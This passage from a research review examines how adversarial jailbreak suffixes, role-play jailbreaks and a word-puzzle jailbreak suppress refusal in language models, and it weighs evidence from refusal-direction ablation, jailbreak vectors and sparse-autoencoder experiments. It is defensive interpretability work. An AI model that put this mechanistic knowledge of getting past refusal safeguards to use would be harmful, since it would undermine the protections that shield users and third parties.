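Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim for a targeted mechanism in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They argue that very different attacks all work by removing the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature. They tested GCG, handwritten jailbreaks and two automated prompt-rewriting methods on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

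For each method, they averaged the change in activations over all successful attacks and compared the result with the reverse of the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was well above a random baseline in all three models. The plotted scales end at about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma, so the attacks also shared a good deal of change that was not along this direction.

The averaging makes this result compatible with interference. If every suffix activated a different set of unrelated features, those features would largely cancel in the average, leaving the fall in refusal that all the suffixes share. In the earlier example with 40 small overlaps, each shift has a cosine of only 0.32 with the reverse of the refusal direction, but the average of 100 such shifts would have a cosine of about 0.96. Comparing the shifts one attack at a time would avoid this problem.

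Yu and colleagues next reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal component at its average value for the same requests without an attack. Success rates fell sharply for all four methods, with no loss of quality in the answers. This is causal evidence, but Arditi and colleagues had already shown that increasing this component can make a model refuse a harmless question about yoga. Restoring it might therefore block an attack that worked in some other way. A useful control would be to set the component to the same value on harmless prompts and count how many the model refuses.

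They also used the refusal direction in a training method, ReFAT, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while that direction is missing from its activations. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three graders.

| Training | No attack | GCG | Direct removal of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 50.8% |
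| Adversarial changes to token embeddings | 7.4% | 11.8% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial changes to the residual stream | 3.3% | 9.1% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

In one model, ReFAT halved GCG's success rate, while ordinary refusal training on the same data did not reduce it. The rate fell further in the other two models, from 63.5% to 16.6% in Mistral and from 61.4% to 11.6% in Gemma. These results fit the explanation that suffixes work by removing the refusal direction, because a model trained not to depend on that direction should resist them.

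However, the two methods that use other adversarial changes protected Llama against GCG slightly better than ReFAT did, even though directly removing the refusal direction still often worked on the resulting models. Those methods may have made the refusal direction harder for a suffix to reach, which would fit the targeted account, but they may also have reduced some other weakness. ReFAT's success therefore does not establish that GCG depends on the refusal direction.

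Some suffixes still worked after ReFAT. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, the suffix led the model to answer in Italian or heavy slang. They suggest that the harmless requests used to compute the direction did not cover such language. These suffixes may have worked through identifiable features that represent language and style, rather than through a collection of unrelated ones.

### Jailbreak vectors

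In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the model's activations at the last token of the instruction, then subtracted the average for the plain requests from the average for the jailbroken versions. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type of jailbreak moves the activations.

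In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful translation into Italian were much less similar to these vectors, so the similarity isn't just a general property of the models' activations.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector at a middle layer while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. In all three models for which they built a vector from GCG suffixes, subtracting it reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. Most of the jailbreaks it stopped were readable text, such as role-play or instructions about the answer's format. In Vicuna 13B, each vector left at most 13.1% of the jailbreaks working on average, while a random vector of the same length left 66.2% working.

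Subtraction also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B, the model in which subtraction stopped jailbreaks most reliably, so some of the protection there may have come from general disruption. In the Vicuna models, accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points, and the models usually responded to subtraction with a direct refusal. Adding jailbreak vectors caused harmful answers far more often than adding a random vector did.

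Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction to find out what the vectors share. They used pairs of requests in which a language model had rewritten the harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. Successful jailbreaks usually made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction. The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

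| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Much of the vectors' protective effect depended on harmfulness, except in MPT 7B, where removing it made almost no difference. Two newer Llama models showed the same dependence as most of the others. The Llama results come from only 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model, because few jailbreak types worked on those models.

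The vectors still did better than random ones after losing their harmfulness component, so they share something besides that component. Ball and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak lowered harmfulness and how often it succeeded. A jailbreak that asks for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops in harmfulness but worked on only 32.7% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time in Qwen1.5 14B with a comparatively small drop. These results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

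The shared component is harder to explain by interference than the shared fall in refusal, because there is no obvious reason for gibberish and role-play to activate the same unrelated features. The component could represent the model's preparation to comply, in which case the vectors would resemble one another because the attacks succeeded, even if they succeeded in different ways.

### A jailbreak traced through features

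*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in more detail. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle, then asked how to make the weapon. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a learned dictionary of features, similar to an SAE, and estimated how much each active feature contributed to a chosen output token.

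When a user asked directly, features for the weapon and for making things activated features for a dangerous request, which activated more general harmful-request features and led to a refusal. In the puzzle version, the model assembled the word a few letters at a time as it wrote, and the features for the weapon did not activate beforehand. Even after it had written the word, the two most relevant refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels for the direct request. The model began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence.

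The researchers tested this explanation by activating one feature for making the weapon as soon as the word appeared. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for the word in general never made refusal the most likely outcome. This difference supports the idea that the model was missing a specific link between the weapon and the request to make it. However, the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal activity, and their method could not show why the refusal features had stayed weak.

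This is a good example of a jailbreak that people can explain through the meanings of features, but it is only one prompt, written in ordinary words and partly successful. An optimised suffix may work quite differently. The puzzle kept refusal from starting, whereas the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied weakened a signal that the request alone reliably produced.

### What is in dispute

The two accounts can both be true, because a suffix might suppress the refusal direction through interference. In that case, measurements of the refusal direction alone would seem to favour the targeted account. Most of the evidence in this section concerns the suffix's effect on refusal or harmfulness and does not show how the suffix produced it.

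The accounts tend to combine two separate questions: how many features carry the effect, and whether those features affect refusal because of what they represent or because their directions happen to overlap with that of refusal. If a suffix weakened thirty features that all concern harmful requests, the effect would be widespread but not accidental. A suffix could also activate a single feature for, say, railway timetables that happens to point strongly away from refusal, and that effect would be concentrated and accidental.

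The first possibility is realistic, because refusal seems to involve many related features. In the same Transformer Circuits Thread paper, researchers examined 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals and fell loosely into groups by meaning. Counting the features that a suffix changes therefore cannot show which possibility is correct without a way to judge how those features relate to refusal.

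In principle, an overlap between features is accidental if it would disappear in a model with enough room to keep them apart. A learned connection would remain, because it helps the model do what its training rewarded. Nobody can directly vary how crowded the features are in a real language model, so experimenters need indirect signs, such as whether two features have related descriptions or often occur together in ordinary text. These signs can be wrong, as Gong and colleagues' overlapping pairs showed.

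The two questions, together with the limits of current dictionaries, leave four candidate routes from a suffix to a harmful answer.

| Route | Number of features | Why they affect refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Many accidental overlaps | Dozens or more | Crowding gives each a small overlap with refusal |
| A few strong overlaps | A handful | Crowding gives each a large overlap with refusal |
| Features that bear on refusal by meaning | Few or many | The model learned to connect them with refusing or complying |
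| Activity the dictionary does not capture | Unknown | Unknown |

The first route is the interference account, and the third, when it involves only a few features, is the usual form of the targeted account. The second resembles both, because its features would be few enough to identify and guard but would have no sensible connection to refusal. A single suffix could use several routes at once, and the routes could differ between suffixes.

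The fourth route is a gap in the measurements, and any of the other three could be hidden in it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes such a gap in a failed version of the word-puzzle jailbreak, which spelled out the weapon's name with spaces between the letters. Claude refused, but not for the reason the earlier trace suggested, because no feature specific to making the weapon seemed to be involved. It also refused when the researchers changed the request to a harmless one about detecting the weapon. When they traced the early harmful-request features back to their causes, they mostly reached reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that the features don't capture. Unusual spelling was enough to cause this, so it could also happen with optimised suffixes, which are even more unusual.

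## Does attack success rise with the number of active latents?

If a suffix defeats refusal by adding up many small overlaps, it has to activate many features, so successful suffixes should activate more SAE latents, on average, than failed ones. A suffix that acts on one refusal feature or a few attention heads doesn't have to activate many features, so the targeted account predicts no particular relationship between success and the number of active latents (L0).

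The interference account predicts that attack success rises with the number of active latents, but the association may be loose because the signs of the overlaps matter as well as their number. In the running example, the 40 features cancel the refusal readout only because every overlap is negative, so a failed suffix could activate just as many latents as a successful one. Extra features still help the attacker by making large shifts more common. If each string activated 40 such features whose overlaps had random signs, about one string in a trillion would lower the readout by 1.0. With 160 features, about one in a thousand would.

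### Counts in image models

Gorton and Lewis counted active latents in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition. They compared clean images with images altered by two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM takes a single step and usually fools a classifier less often than PGD, which takes several.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
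| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Both attacks raised the average count everywhere, as the interference account predicts. In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled it, while FGSM barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that has built up over the earlier layers. They have also corrected an error in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

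The first layer fits less well, because the weaker attack activates more latents there. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, so its images may be noisier. If noise alone can add ten latents in the first layer, some of the increase in other layers may also be unrelated to fooling the network. Gorton and Lewis did not include images with random noise, which would have shown how much of the increase comes from noise.

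The large increase in the last stage has another possible cause. PGD usually keeps perturbing the input after the classifier's prediction has changed, which makes the network increasingly confident in the wrong class. The extra latents could result from that confidence rather than cause the error. Recording L0 after every step would help distinguish these explanations, since latents that cause the error should become active before the prediction changes.

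More importantly, Gorton and Lewis report only averages and do not relate L0 to success on individual images. Their standard errors imply that the last-stage count for clean images has a standard deviation of about 21 latents, so the PGD average is more than ten standard deviations above the clean one. A count that high could be used to identify nearly every image attacked with PGD, including any on which the attack failed. The simplest improvement would be to compare L0 between images on which one attack, at one strength, succeeded and images on which it failed.

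Stevinson and colleagues did include a noise control in an exploratory study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They compared 10,000 images that the model classified correctly with a successful adversarial version and a randomly noised version of each. The noise was a reasonable control because the model still classified 98% of the noisy images correctly. They counted active latents at several layers, using a high and a low activation threshold, both at the token that summarises the image and across the tokens for its parts.

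They published the counts only as histograms, without averages or a stated conclusion, and described the work as preliminary. The design could show whether attacks activate more latents than harmless noise does, but every attack in the sample succeeded, so it could not show whether L0 predicts success.

### Evidence from language models

A limited search found no study that counts the active latents on jailbreak prompts and relates the count to success, though several come close. Saiyed and colleagues found that suffixes made for different models share more of their strongest latents with one another than with random text, but they compared a fixed number of top latents for each suffix. Assogba and colleagues measured L0 for 13 SAEs on their own prompts to see whether sparser SAEs are better for steering a model away from jailbreaks, and found no consistent relationship. In *Understanding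 Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how jailbreaks affect the latents that causally mediate refusal in two open chat models, which is different from counting all active latents.

There is better evidence that latents can change a lot while the model's behaviour does not. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to attack the latents of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. The attack could replace one token of a text or add one at the end. They then read the latents at the end of a short instruction to say what the text was about.

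A one-token attack was often enough to change which latents were strongest. In Gemma 2 9B, the attack could leave a text sharing only 20% to 30% of its strongest latents with its original version, or nearly double the number it shared with an unrelated text. Even swapping in an ordinary synonym, chosen without any search, changed about 30% of the strongest latents.

The model's representation of the text seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect properties such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by between 0 and 2.3 points for harmful requests. When they had the models summarise the altered texts, the summaries sometimes differed from the originals but rarely reflected the new token.

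A probe measures only one direction, so a stable reading does not show that the rest of the activation stayed the same. Li and colleagues also did not test refusal, and their overlap measure tracks which latents are strongest, not how many are active. Still, a suffix could change which latents are strongest without changing the model's judgement of a request. A difference in latents between a jailbreak and a plain request is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the jailbreak.

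### What can distort the count

The test cannot use a TopK SAE, because its L0 never varies. Assogba and colleagues used a TopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 can vary, for the Gemma 2 models. Gorton and Lewis trained both ReLU and TopK SAEs and do not say which kind produced their L0 values, but it was presumably the ReLU kind, since the values vary.

Unusual text is the most obvious confound. Optimised suffixes are full of odd punctuation and word fragments, which might raise L0 whether or not the suffix works. I found no measurement of this effect. Unusual text could also lower L0, because SAEs are trained mainly on ordinary text and may have no latents for some of the activations it produces.

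Larger activations can raise the count too. On the first token in the earlier SAE example, a latent with a value of 0.4 fell below the JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. If all the values on that token grew by 30%, the latent would reach 0.52 and count as active, although the token would represent nothing new. The count also depends on the threshold, since a low one includes many weak latents that may have little influence on the model.

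The choice of layer can reverse the answer. In ResNet18, the weaker attack activates more latents in the first layer but fewer in the last stage. An experimenter with dozens of layers to choose from could easily find one that supports either account, so experimenters should choose the layers in advance or report all of them.

Choosing where to count active latents is a harder problem. A count over the suffix's own tokens mostly describes the suffix as a piece of text. The natural place to count is the last chat-template token, where the model computes the first word of its answer, but SAEs may work worst there. Assogba and colleagues leave special tokens, including chat-template markers, out of their intervention because these tokens are generally unlike the SAEs' training data. Saiyed and colleagues also exclude special tokens from their analysis of activations. A study of L0 would need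 to check the reconstruction error at these positions before relying on the counts.

### Comparing successful and failed suffixes

A better experiment would compare successful and failed suffixes from the same search. Both would be optimised gibberish of similar length, so most of the effect of the text's strangeness would cancel out. Comparing a successful suffix with a plain request or a random string cannot control for strangeness this well.

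The materials already exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues released about 1,200 graded suffixes for Gemma 2, and the public Gemma Scope collection has JumpReLU SAEs for the same family at many layers and sparsity levels. One complication is that some of these SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training. Assogba and colleagues used one of those for the 2-billion-parameter chat model, but used an SAE trained on the chat version for the 9-billion-parameter model.

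The experimenter would pair each suffix with the same set of harmful requests, record L0 at every chat-template token, and grade the answers. The experimenter should then compare suffixes within each request, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others and may also activate more latents. They should also treat suffixes from neighbouring steps of one search as a group, since these may differ by only a token or two and are not independent evidence.

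The experiment should also adjust for three things that could affect both L0 and success: suffix length, the size of the activation vector, and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Adjusting for size could remove part of the effect being tested, because many small overlaps require a longer total shift than one large overlap, so interference can make the activation larger. Reporting the results with and without this adjustment would show how much they depend on it.

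The interference account would gain some support if successful suffixes still activated clearly more latents in several SAEs after these adjustments. A few dozen extra latents should be easy to see. One of the SAEs that Assogba and colleagues used has an average L0 of about 73, so 40 more active latents would be an increase of over 50%.

A null result would be harder to interpret, because the failed suffixes might also activate dozens of unrelated features whose overlaps mostly cancel. A positive result would also leave some doubt, because a successful suffix moves the model from preparing a refusal to preparing a detailed answer, which may itself involve more features. Counting latents at an earlier layer, before the refusal signal has fallen, would reduce that problem, but even a clean correlation would not show that the extra latents caused the jailbreak.

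### Counting the latents an attack needs

An intervention can ask directly how many latents a successful suffix depends on. The experimenter starts with a suffix that works and a matched string that doesn't, then compares the latents at the chat-template tokens. For latent i, let z_i be its value with the successful suffix and z_i* its value with the failed string. If d_i is the latent's direction and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the latent's contribution to the change in the refusal readout is

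(z_i − z_i*)(d_i·r̂)

The latents with the most negative values appear to weaken refusal the most. The experimenter resets these to z_i* one after another, starting with the most negative, and checks after each reset whether the model refuses. Resetting is better than setting every latent to zero because a suffix can also weaken refusal by switching a latent off, and that latent would need to be restored. The experimenter keeps the reconstruction error in place throughout so that only the chosen latents change.

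In the running example, and assuming one latent per feature, the refusal readout would recover as follows.

| Latents reset | Readout with 40 small overlaps | Readout with one large overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Regaining the whole readout takes one reset in one case and 40 in the other. Refusal could return before the readout fully recovers. If a readout of 0.3 is enough to make the model refuse, 12 resets would restore refusal even though all 40 features contributed. The experimenter should therefore plot the readout and the refusal rate after every reset. A steep initial rise would suggest a few important latents, and a long, steady rise would suggest many small contributions.

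Later layers can attend to the suffix again and undo a reset, so the experimenter should either block that attention after the chosen layer or repeat the resets in the later layers. Resetting randomly chosen latents that are equally active would show whether any large disturbance restores refusal. Applying the same changes to harmless requests would show whether they make the model refuse everything. Ranking the latents on one set of requests and testing the ranking on another would guard against overfitting to a small sample.

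Resetting every latent is a useful check. If the model still complies, the suffix must be acting through something the resets did not reach, such as the reconstruction error or another layer, and a low count would mean little.

A high count can also overstate the number of features, because an SAE can split one feature among several latents. Forty latents might represent only five features. Repeating the experiment with smaller and larger dictionaries would reveal this, since a count that rises with dictionary size probably reflects splitting. A high count would not show that the overlaps are accidental either, so researchers would still have to examine what the latents represent.

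### How many latents a defence needs

No published experiment appears to reset latents in this way for optimised suffixes. The closest evidence comes from a defence that Assogba and colleagues built. They compared latent values on the words of a harmful request with those on the same words inside a jailbreak, selected the latents that changed consistently, and pushed these back towards their usual values while the model ran. They used five handwritten jailbreaks to select the latents and tested the defence on 13, in four models.

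Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer models with SAEs worked poorly partly because they changed only a handful. At first sight, this favours the interference account, or at least counts against the idea that one or two latents control everything. The number varied by model, and Llama 3.1 8B needed few enough that the researchers could inspect them all by hand.

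But the defence has to stop many kinds of jailbreak at once. If each kind depended on five latents of its own, stopping a dozen kinds would take 60. Assogba and colleagues also show that changing a fixed set of latents by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. A hundred SAE latents could therefore together represent a single direction, as the targeted account proposes. Adding more latents can also make the total change to the activation larger, so the improvement may come partly from the size of that change. None of the 13 jailbreaks was a GCG suffix.

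Assogba and colleagues' more detailed results on Llama 3.1 8B conflict with the simple prediction about L0. All 25 of the highest-ranked latents were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, and only six were active at all. They conclude that jailbreaks often suppress features that the plain request would activate, instead of introducing new ones. An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it could suppress features only at later positions, such as the chat-template tokens.

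It is unclear what these 25 latents represent. One has a description about freedom of speech, which sounds relevant, but others have descriptions about health-conscious drinks and Java classes. The latent for musicians fires on many passages that mention danger or harm, so a description that seems unrelated can be misleading. Most of the highest-ranked latents also have nearly the same average value on plain requests, about 10.8 to 11, which would be a strange coincidence if they represented a dozen separate concepts. The similar values might instead reflect the request's position in the prompt, since a plain request comes at the beginning and a wrapped one often comes later.

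The selection method would also tend to miss the pattern that the interference account predicts, because it keeps latents that move in the same direction across many requests and jailbreaks. If each jailbreak activated its own set of unrelated features, few of them would recur often enough to pass the statistical test, and most of the features that passed would be ones that jailbreaks share. The resetting experiment avoids this problem by ranking latents separately for each suffix.

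## Do adversarial suffixes survive when activations are replaced by reconstructions?

Substitution passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. This removes the weak activations, so it tests whether they contribute anything more directly than counting active latents, which can't show this. A suffix that depends on many weak activations should stop working under substitution, while one that depends on a few strong activations should still work.

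In the running example, suppose the SAE drops every activation below 0.6 and otherwise recovers each feature's true activity. The harmful request activates the refusal feature at 1.0, so the SAE keeps that feature. If the suffix works through 40 features active at 0.5, the SAE drops them, the refusal readout returns from 0 to 1.0, and the model refuses. If the suffix works through one feature active at 1.25, the SAE keeps it and the refusal readout stays at 0.

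The example assumes that the SAE recovers each feature's true activity, but it may not, because interference also distorts the output of a simple encoder. Such an encoder would output 0 for refusal in both cases and leave it out of the reconstruction, so the model could keep complying even if 40 weak overlaps had caused the jailbreak. A trained encoder can learn to correct for overlaps that are common in ordinary text, but a suffix may create combinations absent from its training data. Survival is therefore weaker evidence for the targeted account than the example suggests.

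### Suffixes in language models

Saiyed and colleagues ran this experiment on jailbreak suffixes, mainly to test SAEs as a defence. They inserted one pretrained SAE at a middle layer of each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. Each condition used about 218 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

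Their main result is that GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. One figure caption describes this as a transfer result, which would mean they made the suffixes on the unmodified models and then ran them with the SAEs in place. The main results table instead describes new suffixes that the attacker optimised through the SAE.

The results for individual models support the table's description, most clearly for BEAST, a gradient-free suffix search. Its reported fall from 19.35% to 9.7% exactly matches the medians for newly optimised suffixes, while the median for transferred suffixes is 10.15%. For GCG, the medians are 53.2% without SAEs, 20.0% for newly optimised suffixes and 13.85% for transferred ones. The reported GCG figures differ slightly from these medians but are again closer to the table's description.

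An attacker who optimises through an SAE may find a different kind of suffix, so the main result is weak evidence of how the original suffixes worked. Testing that requires running the same suffix with and without the SAE. The table gives the success rates for GCG suffixes in both conditions, along with the rates for the requests alone.

| Model | Request alone | Request alone, with SAE | Suffix | Same suffix, with SAE |
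|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 9.6% |
| All | 30.9% | 16.0% | 59.4% | 17.5% |

Without the SAEs, adding a suffix raised the overall success rate by 28.5 percentage points. With them, it raised the rate by 1.5 points, and in three of the six models the request succeeded more often without the suffix. Taken at face value, this favours the explanation that suffixes work through many weak contributions.

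But the SAEs also halved the success rate of requests that had no suffix. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 29.6% to 1.8%. There was no suffix to filter out, so the SAE must have changed the model's behaviour in some other way. It may have made the model more likely to refuse, or made its answers too poor for a grader to count as harmful. The success rate doesn't show which of these happened. The graders in this study also sometimes disagreed widely.

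The BEAST results add little because, even without an SAE, BEAST suffixes did no better than the request alone in five of the six models. The results for transfer between models have the same problem. GCG suffixes made for one model had a median success rate of 8.75% on the others, or 2.65% when both models had an SAE. The medians for requests alone were higher, at 25.6% and 13.1%, so most of these suffixes probably did not help.

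### Sparsity

If weak contributions matter, a suffix should work better with an SAE that keeps more latents. Saiyed and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B with five SAEs for layer 20. They also tested the reverse, optimising a suffix with the SAE in place and then removing the SAE.

| Average active latents (L0) | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix made without the SAE, run with it | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
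| Suffix made with the SAE, run without it | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

The suffixes made without the SAE show the predicted trend, but suffixes that used a strong feature could show it too, because an SAE with a higher L0 usually reconstructs everything more accurately. Even the SAE with an average of 310 active latents cut the success rate from 77.3% to 21.2%. If the suffixes depended on about 40 weak features, that SAE might be expected to keep many of them.

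The reverse case suggests another explanation. If an SAE only filters out weak contributions, any suffix that works with the SAE in place must work through what it keeps, and removing the SAE should do little harm. In the main experiment on Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made with the SAE succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the request alone. When Saiyed and colleagues removed the SAE, these suffixes succeeded 31.2% of the time, hardly more than the 29.6% for the request alone. The other two Gemma models also lost the advantage. (In the Llama and Mistral models, the newly optimised suffixes did no better than the request alone even with the SAE in place.)

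The suffixes may have been fitted to the exact version of the model on which the search ran. Both rows of the table broadly rise with L0, as they would if the important factor were how much the SAE changed the model. Removing the SAE also brings back weak activations that might strengthen refusal, but this explanation seems less likely because the search had not selected them for that effect, so they should mostly cancel.

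A longer search may produce suffixes that are more likely to keep working when the SAE is removed. Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of search steps in a test on 50 requests. The success rate of suffixes made with the SAE and run without it rose from 24% to 64% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 32% to 38% in Gemma 2 9B. The longer search did not help suffixes made without the SAE and run with it. Their success rate stayed at 34% in Llama and fell from 10% to 4% in Gemma.

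The 34% for Llama looks inconsistent with the sparsity results for the same model, where suffixes made without the SAE succeeded only 0.5% of the time with 32 or 64 active latents and 2.3% of the time with 128 or 256. The main experiment inserted an SAE at the same layer and got 22.5%. The sparsity results are also weak evidence for an effect of sparsity, since the difference between 0.5% and 2.3% is one success versus five on 218 requests.

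The results probably differ mostly because they come from different SAEs. The sparsity results come from other SAEs with twice as many latents as the one in the main experiment. The SAE used in the longer-search test is not specified. If it was the one from the main experiment, chance variation from the small number of requests could explain much of the difference between 22.5% and 34%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 22.5% and about 1%. If the choice of SAE can change the result that much, testing with one SAE is not enough to show how a suffix works.

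### The choice of layer

The success rate depends as much on the SAE's layer as on its sparsity. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of suffixes made on the unmodified model ranged from 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5 to 51.4% with one at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues also tested seven layers of Qwen2.5 7B, in which the suffixes succeeded 58.8% of the time without an SAE. With an SAE, the rate was zero at layer 7, 32.4% at layer 19 and 59.6% at layer 23.

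If a suffix still works when a late layer's activations are replaced by reconstructions, the result doesn't favour either interference or a targeted mechanism. Earlier layers may already have turned a weakened refusal signal into a clear signal to answer, which an SAE would reconstruct however the suffix had weakened refusal. Substitution is more informative at the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

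Very early layers have a different problem. With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, 12.2% of requests without a suffix succeeded, but only 0.9% of requests with one did. If the SAE had merely filtered out the suffix's influence, the two rates should have been about the same. The SAE may have distorted the suffix so badly that the model could no longer give a useful answer, or the distorted text may have prompted a refusal.

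### Shared latents and search gradients

Saiyed and colleagues also compared the sets of latents most active for each suffix, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either. The index averaged 0.36 for pairs of suffixes and 0.09 for a suffix and a random text. For two sets of 100 latents, those values would mean about 53 and 17 shared latents.

They conclude that different searches converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why some suffixes transfer between models. This would fit the targeted account better than the interference account, since there is no obvious reason for separate searches to find the same unrelated features. But the appendix also compares the random texts with one another and reports an average of 0.33. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, the random texts were at least as similar to one another as the suffixes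 were. The suffixes therefore differ from random text as a group, but they are not unusually alike. Latents for odd punctuation and broken words could produce the same result.

Saiyed and colleagues also analysed the gradients that GCG follows during its search. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity between gradients from successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80 when the SAE was in place. The average loss, which measures how far the search is from its goal, rose from 0.82 to 1.08. The gradients also became slightly more concentrated in a few directions. The researchers interpret this as a bottleneck that constrains the search. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity and the loss also rose, but the gradients did not become measurably more concentrated.

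These measurements help explain why suffixes are harder to find with an SAE in place, but they do not show how a finished suffix works. Saiyed and colleagues did not block any gradients, but the search may also be harder simply because a latent that is off has a gradient of zero, which gives no information about which tokens would switch it on. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked very sparse toy networks.

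### The same test on images

Stevinson and colleagues tried substitution on images and got nearly the opposite result. They inserted SAEs into CLIP one layer at a time, using the images on which their attack had succeeded along with the clean and noisy versions. They did this to check that the SAEs preserved the attack's effect before comparing latents, not to provide evidence about the mechanism.

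| Accuracy | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Noisy images | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Attacked images | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Accuracy on the attacked images rose to no more than 0.11 with the SAEs. It would have returned to nearly the level for clean images if the SAEs had removed the cause of the errors. The largest gain came at the layer where the SAE reduced accuracy on clean images the most. Some of that gain may be accidental, since the correct label often ranks second on an attacked image and a disturbance can move it back to first.

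By the reasoning in the running example, this result favours an explanation based on a few strong contributions. That is a difficulty for the interference account, which was first proposed to explain image attacks. But these SAEs may have kept weak activations that a stricter threshold would drop. Interference in an earlier layer could also have produced strong features for the wrong class before the activation reached the SAE.

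Image attacks may also be more robust to reconstruction error. An attack on an image often continues after the classifier's answer has changed, so a small error in the reconstruction is not enough to change the answer back. The same error could undo a suffix that barely gets a model to comply. The two results could therefore differ because one attack pushed its model further past the threshold, even if both attacks work by the same mechanism.

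### Other reasons for a suffix to fail

Almost any disturbance might break a brittle suffix. Saiyed and colleagues mention a defence that adds random noise to a model's token embeddings and can reduce GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to zero. This defence does not use an SAE or separate weak features from strong ones. If an SAE stops suffixes in the same way, the result is evidence only that the suffixes are fragile.

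The obvious control is to replace the reconstruction error with random error of the same size, but the type of random error matters. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated an earlier experiment that had seemed to show a serious flaw in SAEs. They confirmed that replacing GPT-2's activation with an SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

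Real activations, however, vary much more in some directions than in others, so the model hardly uses most random directions. When Lee and Heimersheim used random changes that better matched real activations, the difference mostly disappeared, although it still depended on the layer, and they concluded that the effects of SAE error were no longer abnormally high. A control for the jailbreak test should use these better-matched changes, because a suffix might survive an ordinary random change and fail with an SAE even if the SAE's error had no unusual effect.

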